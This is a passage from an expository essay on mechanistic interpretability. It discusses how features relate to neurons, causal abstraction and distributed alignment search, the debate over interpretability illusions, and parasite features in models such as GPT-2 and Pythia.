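There are other ways to set ψ to 0. Subtraction leaves the layer's value along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) at 0.5, so it preserves any other feature that this direction represents. If the neurons cannot go below zero, the only possible state with ψ = 0 is both neurons off, which also erases the 0.5. The researcher therefore can't both preserve the rest of the layer's information and keep the neurons within their normal range.

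Under NDC, a phenomenon's constituents are a minimal set of parts such that every cause of the phenomenon must change at least one of them. Nothing can change ψ without changing φ₁ or φ₂, so the pair is coupled with ψ. Neither neuron alone is coupled with ψ, because, for example, a change in φ₂ can alter ψ while φ₁ stays at 1. Both are therefore constituents of the feature. If we add a third neuron with a weight of zero, minimality excludes it, because the first two are coupled with ψ without it. Different values of the constituents can give the same value of ψ, as with the membrane currents. For example, (φ₁, φ₂) = (1.4, 0.2) also gives ψ = 1.0.

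In a real network, a learned direction rarely has a weight of exactly zero on any neuron. Each MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and NDC would count nearly all of them as constituents of a typical learned feature in that block. The betweenness view had a similar problem with components that have tiny effects. A researcher could ignore neurons with small weights, but NDC doesn't justify this, because a cause that acts only on such a neuron still changes ψ a little.

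### Definition or discovery

These conclusions follow from the equation that defines ψ, so we did not need an experiment to reach them. If we had chosen the direction (0.8, −0.6), or a random one, we could have used NDC to find its constituents just as easily, whether or not the network used that direction. A researcher who studies a network can measure all the parts and has to find out which wholes are worth describing, unlike Hodgkin and Huxley, who had a whole and needed to find its parts.

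Researchers do discover that a particular direction carries the information a model uses. If d represents whether the subject is plural, and the model uses d to choose between "is" and "are", then changing the subject must change ψ, and that change in ψ must affect the verb. These claims are about what lies between an input and an output, so the betweenness view does apply to the feature's place in the whole computation. The feature is a whole made up of its neurons and also a part of the process that chooses the verb, just as ALML's firing is both a whole and a part.

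### Causal abstraction

Researchers often test such claims with *causal abstraction*, a relation between two causal models that Beckers and Halpern defined in 2019. Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2021, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose it as the theoretical foundation of mechanistic interpretability. The low-level model describes the network's neurons, and the high-level model describes an algorithm with a few variables. A map τ (tau) translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. Roughly, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention under consideration:

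τ(network's state after the intervention) = algorithm's state after the corresponding intervention

For example, suppose that the two neurons receive an input x, that φ₁ = x and φ₂ = x/2, and that the network's output is ψ. The output always equals x. A simple algorithm for the same task stores x in a variable F and then outputs F. The map τ translates the neurons' state into F by calculating 0.6φ₁ + 0.8φ₂.

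To test this, we run the network on x = 1 and give the feature the value it would have on x = 3. This raises ψ by 2, so we add 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the neurons' state of (1, 0.5). The result is (2.2, 2.1), and the output is 1.32 + 1.68 = 3. If we run the algorithm on 1 and set F to 3, it also outputs 3. Researchers call this kind of activation patching an *interchange intervention*. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

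Causal abstraction describes the two levels with separate causal models. Within each model, causes run from earlier steps to later ones. τ translates between the models, but neither level causes the other. To set F to 3, we put the neurons into a state that τ translates as F = 3. Baumgartner and Gebharter's argument against ideal interventions on wholes requires ψ and φ to be variables in a single causal model, so it does not apply here.

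In the strictest version, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own set of neurons, and no two sets overlap. This is too strict for features that share neurons, so researchers allow an *alignment map*, which first rewrites a layer's state in new coordinates. In our example, the new coordinates could be the values along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) instead of φ₁ and φ₂. Geiger and colleagues developed *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to find such coordinates. DAS trains a rotation of the layer until patching one of the new coordinates changes the network's output in the same way that changing the corresponding variable changes the algorithm's output.

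### Wholes and parts in one model

A single model can also include both levels. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) give the example of total cholesterol, which they treat as the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. An ordinary causal model lets us set every variable independently, so we could set LDL to 100, HDL to 50 and the total to 300, which is impossible. They therefore add a non-causal *constraint*, LDL + HDL = total, that every state of the model must satisfy. The constraint represents a failure of what Woodward calls independent fixability.

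If we set total cholesterol to 200, we may contradict the equations that determine LDL and HDL from diet and other causes. Beckers and colleagues solve this with a second kind of intervention, which disconnects a variable from its equation without giving it a value. For example, we could set the total and disconnect LDL, which would take whatever value the constraint requires.

The relation between a feature and its neurons fits this framework well. Let the constraint be ψ = 0.6φ₁ + 0.8φ₂. If we set ψ to 0 and disconnect both neurons, the constraint allows every state on a line, including (0, 0) and (0.4, −0.3). Subtracting the feature selects the state on that line closest to the original one. "Remove the feature" therefore doesn't fully specify an experiment, just as "lower her cholesterol" doesn't fully specify a treatment, since the effect may depend on which kind of cholesterol is lowered.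 But the framework can't determine which directions should have a variable, because we have to supply the constraint ourselves.

### A patch through a dormant unit

An interchange intervention can succeed even if the network doesn't normally use the patched direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x by way of three hidden units:

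- h₁ = x, and its weight to the output is 0.
- h₂ = 0, and its weight to the output is 2.
- h₃ = x, and its weight to the output is 1.

The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the signal. The first unit responds to the input but doesn't connect to the output, and the second is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but no input activates it.

We can patch the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. If we run the network on x = 1 and give this direction its value from a run on x = 5, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction stored the input. But the patch works only because it activates h₂, which is never active when the network runs unpatched.

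This also shows that MIE's matching condition is harder to satisfy for wholes than for single parts. The patched direction has exactly the value that x = 5 produces, so the feature matches. Its constituents do not, because the first two units are 5 and 0 on x = 5 but 3 and 2 after the patch. Many combinations of neuron values give the same feature value, so an experimenter can set a feature to a natural value by putting its neurons into an unnatural state.

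Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, on the task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They used DAS to find directions that seemed to carry information about which name came first. Patching such a direction should make the model prefer the wrong name. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right one, where 100 per cent removes the preference and more than 100 reverses it:

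| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| a whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| a learned direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction, without the part that the output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| the whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| a learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching just one direction inside the block greatly weakened it. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues dropped the part of the direction that cannot influence the block's output. They conclude that patching had activated a normally dormant part of the direction by way of this part, as with h₁ and h₂ in the small network. But they regard the direction in the residual stream as a faithful representation, partly because it kept most of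 its effect in a similar test.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, show that the same test would reject h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the small network. The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of two perpendicular parts, (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The output weights ignore the first part, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. If we patch only the second part from x = 5 into x = 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. So h₃ also loses most of its effect when we drop the part that the output weights ignore.

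Wu and colleagues hold that the supposed illusion is only a fact about how the network's activations are arranged. They also interpret the GPT-2 result as a failure to find anything, because the patch changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers. Makelov and colleagues reasonably reply to this second point that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components that each shifted the preference by half would together change the answer.

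The reply seems to show that the test is unreliable, but not that GPT-2 normally uses the direction in the MLP block. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in the small network the distinction between dormant, disconnected and signal-carrying units is artificial. If we rotate the coordinates of the hidden layer, the halfway direction can take the role of h₃. That network is linear, so nothing about its computation makes h₁, h₂ and h₃ its real parts. An MLP block, however, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives us some reason to treat the neurons as more than an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper published in 2024.

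### When a part has more effect than the whole

In GPT-2's residual stream, too, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole of which it is a part. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. They prove that if we divide a layer's state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. In the small linear network the sum is exact. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives these changes in the output:

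| What we patch | Change in output |
|---|---|
| the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | +4 |
| the direction perpendicular to it in the same plane | −4 |
| h₃ | +4 |
| all three units | +4 |

The first two directions cancel each other whenever the whole state changes. Changing part of a layer can therefore affect the output more than changing the whole layer, if the rest of the layer has an opposing effect. A large effect therefore doesn't show that a researcher has isolated the feature more cleanly.

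Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that DAS tends to select such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. On one benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median score for DAS was two to three times the score for patching the whole state. They changed only the objective, making its target the effect of switching the whole input. In the last state before the output, this brought the learned direction's effect close to the target across fourteen models, so most of the excess came from the method rather than the networks.

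Comparing any learned feature with the whole layer is therefore useful, but a feature can pass this check and still be misleading. In the table above, for example, the halfway direction has an effect of +4, the same as the whole layer.

### Many maps for one network

Even when the results of every intervention fit an algorithm, a different algorithm or a different mapping between algorithm and network may fit too. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One of them computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced this network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent logic-gate interpretations, for a total of 45,543. When they started from candidate algorithms and looked for matching parts of the network,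 they found 159 perfect mappings. A network trained on images of handwritten digits contained 3,209 circuits that met their criteria.

The number of interpretations is a more serious problem than the number of circuits. As with the two kidneys, spare routes let many subsets of the parts produce the behaviour, and the circuits may all belong to one larger mechanism. The interpretations, however, assign different computations to the *same* parts. A unit that is high only when both its inputs are on computes "and" if high means true, but "not both" if high means false. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even a given pair of low-level and high-level models can have more than one alignment, so ambiguity can remain after an algorithm is chosen.

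The problem becomes extreme if we allow any alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. The most important assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has a state that produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from a layer's state and substitute a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

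Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps in practice. In one task, a network has to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With a complicated nonlinear map, an untrained network reached more than 80 per cent interchange intervention accuracy. On the task with two names, untrained language models reached 100 per cent, although they could not do the task. In these cases the map must have supplied much of the computation. When they tested the maps on names that were not in the training sentences, accuracy was low, so testing on new kinds of input can catch some of these false matches.

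The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers do. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on a language model, linear maps became more accurate during training, roughly as the model learned the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a large pretrained language model. But small networks trained from scratch sometimes have nonlinear representations, and researchers who search only for linear ones will not find any others.

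### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false matches. Its example is an imagined language model that makes verbs agree with plural subjects, with one added neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The new neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. But a linear map can combine it with the direction that controls the verb. If we patch the combined direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the model switches from "is" to "are", as if the verb depended on the subject's gender.

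Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Both directions may be active in normal use, unlike the dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' example, so the patched state need not look unusual. Sutter and colleagues found such a feature for gender and verbs in the language model Pythia-1b, using maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS. They also proved that rotations alone can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

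Some parasites are plausible, unlike the idea that English verbs agree with gender. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a language model might do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional part of a layer that seemed to store the carried one, because patching it changed the tens digit as expected. But when they removed this part, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1. As they acknowledge, other components might have compensated, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2. Even so, this is fairly strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on that part to add.

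A parasite feature fails as a causal intermediate for much the same reason as the neuron in Baumgartner and Casini's worm with three backgrounds. The input can change the feature or neuron, and changing it can change the output, but no active route runs from the input through it to the output. NDC cannot detect this failure because a parasite's value is still a weighted sum of neurons, so those neurons constitute it just as they would constitute a feature that the model uses. To decide whether a direction belongs in an explanation of the model's behaviour, we need causal evidence about how the model works when nobody is patching it.

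### What counts as a component of a network

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should not assume a network has a single correct set of basic parts. The best way to divide it may depend on what we want to explain. A direction spread over thousands of neurons can be a component of the mechanism for choosing a verb, while a single neuron may be a better unit for explaining the effect of one piece of hardware or one pruned connection.

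In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to refer to real entities in the model and describe the causal steps between them. These entities can be features as well as neurons, provided the features really exist in the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare valid explanations by virtues such as accuracy and simplicity, so a description in terms of a few features can be better than one in terms of every neuron, even if both are valid.

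These positions are compatible, and neither makes the choice of components arbitrary. Once we decide to explain the choice of a verb, whether the subject affects the verb through a given direction is a matter of fact. The parasite for gender fails this causal test, however simple it is. Simplicity helps us choose only among descriptions that pass the test.

We should also avoid listing a feature and its neurons as separate contributors to one result. The network that copies x outputs 1.0 when x = 1. The first neuron contributes 0.6 of this, the second contributes 0.4, and the feature contributes the full 1.0. Adding all three would give 2.0, twice the actual output, because the feature's contribution consists of the two neurons' contributions.
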